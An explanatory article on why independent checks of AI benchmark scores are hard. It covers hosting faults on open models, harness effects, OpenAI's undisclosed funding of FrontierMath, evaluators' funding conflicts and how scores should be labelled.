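The tested model may not be available. OpenAI never sold the December version of o3, so Epoch could only test its successor. The prompts may also be unpublished. Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, told Latent Space that Google got Gemini 1.0 Ultra to beat GPT-4 on the multiple-choice test MMLU by showing it 32 worked examples per topic. He thinks Google never published those examples, which would have prevented outsiders from repeating the test exactly even if they had access to the model.

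Cost is another obstacle. Hill-Smith and his co-founder paid for their first tests themselves, spending hundreds of dollars in total. Reasoning models and agents have made testing far more expensive, and every repeat costs the full price again. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that startups and academic laboratories struggle to afford the testing. An evaluator on a small budget may run a test only once, and noise can then hide a real gap between its result and the developer's score.

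Open models bring a further difficulty, because evaluators often pay a hosting company to run them. Epoch AI tested five open models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the host and averaging four runs for each. Every model's score depended on the host to some degree. Epoch found these faults, among others:

| Fault | Where Epoch saw it | Would another try help? |
|---|---|---|
| The host refuses requests because there are too many | Several hosts, especially for the Chinese model GLM-4.6 | Often, after a wait |
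| The answer is empty or stops early | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks | Only if the evaluator notices |
| The real answer limit is lower than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras | No |
| The reasoning-effort setting gets lost | Amazon Bedrock, through the intermediary OpenRouter | No |

If a host loses 10% of answers at random, a model that should score 80% scores 72%. Retrying each lost answer up to three times would almost eliminate that loss, because the chance of four failures in a row is 1 in 10,000. Retries don't help when the host limits answer length, because the same long answer will hit the limit again. A limit lowers scores most on hard questions, which usually need more reasoning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B needed more than 32,000 tokens on some GPQA questions, so Epoch had to exclude some hosts from that test because their limits were too low.

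Hosts handled the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want independent scores when a model is new. In this experiment, Epoch counted the remaining errors as wrong answers to show how much hosts affect scores. For its published scores, it normally retries until no errors remain.

Epoch says evaluators have to experiment with hosts until they can reproduce a known score. This catches many faults, but if the known score comes from the developer, the result is not a fully independent check on that score.

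The programming interface can also lower a score. Many evaluators use OpenAI's older interface because most hosts offer a compatible version, but Anthropic makes only some of its features available through it. Epoch's documentation lists the older interface for OpenAI's own models too, so Epoch's scores for those models may be slightly low on agentic tests. OpenAI traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor ARC-AGI-3 result to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning, and wrote that it had seen the same fault cause low scores on other public benchmarks.

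OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own tests support it. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, OpenAI's context handling used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

An evaluator can follow a sound protocol and still depend on a company it tests. Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the connection became public on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's record score. Epoch added one sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

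Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

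Epoch explained that it had approached several potential funders, and that its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. But it acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, so the secrecy clause doesn't explain why contributors didn't know this. In a reply on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that it should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

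Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that even this test couldn't show how a model does on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen, because OpenAI would own and see the holdout problems.

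Romer is right that this is weaker than a fully hidden test. A developer could hire mathematicians to solve 50 problems, or train its model on similar ones. But that would take much more effort than using an answer key, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did either. GPT-5 Pro, a later OpenAI model, did no better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see than on the rest.

Because OpenAI owned the problems, it could test o3 privately and choose what to disclose. For ARC-AGI, it had needed ARC Prize to run the test.

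Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on FrontierMath's results page. In its *FrontierMath* announcement of a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch credits a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and promises not to give any company exclusive access. Epoch owns this benchmark and sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. According to *About FrontierMath*, anyone can buy access, but OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026.

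This is a clear improvement, because the problems are unsolved, so there are no answers to leak, and a buyer must tell Epoch when the program accepts a solution. But Epoch doesn't mention any duty to report failed attempts, so the public may learn that a company solved a problem without learning how many tries it took.

### Other evaluators' funding

Epoch's money comes mainly from philanthropy, but Epoch AI's *Our Funding* also discloses contracts with large AI companies and investments in AI and semiconductor shares. The shares give Epoch a small financial interest in AI looking impressive, though probably not in any particular company's score. OpenRouter, the intermediary in the hosting tests, paid for the tests on its platform. Epoch kept control of the text, in which it attributes several faults to hosts it reached through OpenRouter.

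Artificial Analysis sells reports to businesses and private testing to AI companies, including ones it ranks. Its founders say nobody pays to appear in the public ranking, but an evaluator could still hesitate to publish a result that upsets a large customer. Artificial Analysis's best safeguard is to test models through accounts opened under other names, in case a company has given it a better model than the public gets. Hill-Smith says no company has objected, because each wants to be sure that its rivals can't cheat.

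Five AI companies sponsored ARC Prize when the verification programme began. Under the policy, sponsors have no access to hidden tasks and cannot delay results. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it or publishing its results. A panel of outside academics reviews the methods but not every result.

Such rules matter most when the test items are secret. Secrecy protects against leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking individual answers, so readers have to rely more on the evaluator's honesty. With GPQA, anyone who suspects Epoch of marking an answer unfairly can look it up in the log.

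### Checking scores around a launch

An independent score helps most in the days around a launch, when most people compare models. ARC Prize promises to publish within 30 days of a model's release. For a model that is already public, the deadline is 30 days after testing ends, if that comes first. Epoch took two days for o3.

Evaluators can have a score ready on launch day if developers give them early access. But the preview may differ from the product, as it did with o3, so evaluators should repeat at least part of the test on the public version. They may also be lenient with a developer to keep getting early access. ARC Prize's policy of refusing embargoes beyond its deadline reduces that risk, but the deadline for an unreleased model depends on its release. If a developer abandons a model after a poor result, the policy doesn't require ARC Prize to publish the result.

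Better funding would help independent evaluators run the most expensive tests. Philanthropic grants and government programmes let them avoid taking money from the companies they test, but a single agentic run can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It seems acceptable for a developer to pay for the computation if the evaluator fixes the items, settings and publication date beforehand and publishes the results regardless. Money from several rival developers is also safer than money from one, since the evaluator can more easily manage without any single sponsor.

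Marking scores that nobody has replicated takes almost no effort, and Artificial Analysis appears to do a version of this already. Its model pages can show an estimate while an independent evaluation is pending, according to Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language models. A plain "not replicated" label would apply to most published scores, so readers would learn little from it about any of them. A label that named the check would be more useful, for example "developer's test only" or "released model, hidden items".

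People can leave out a score's label when they repeat it, even if the label is good. ARC Prize labelled Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores by harness, but The Next Web's launch coverage compared the higher one with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard-harness score without a caveat, as the publication acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.
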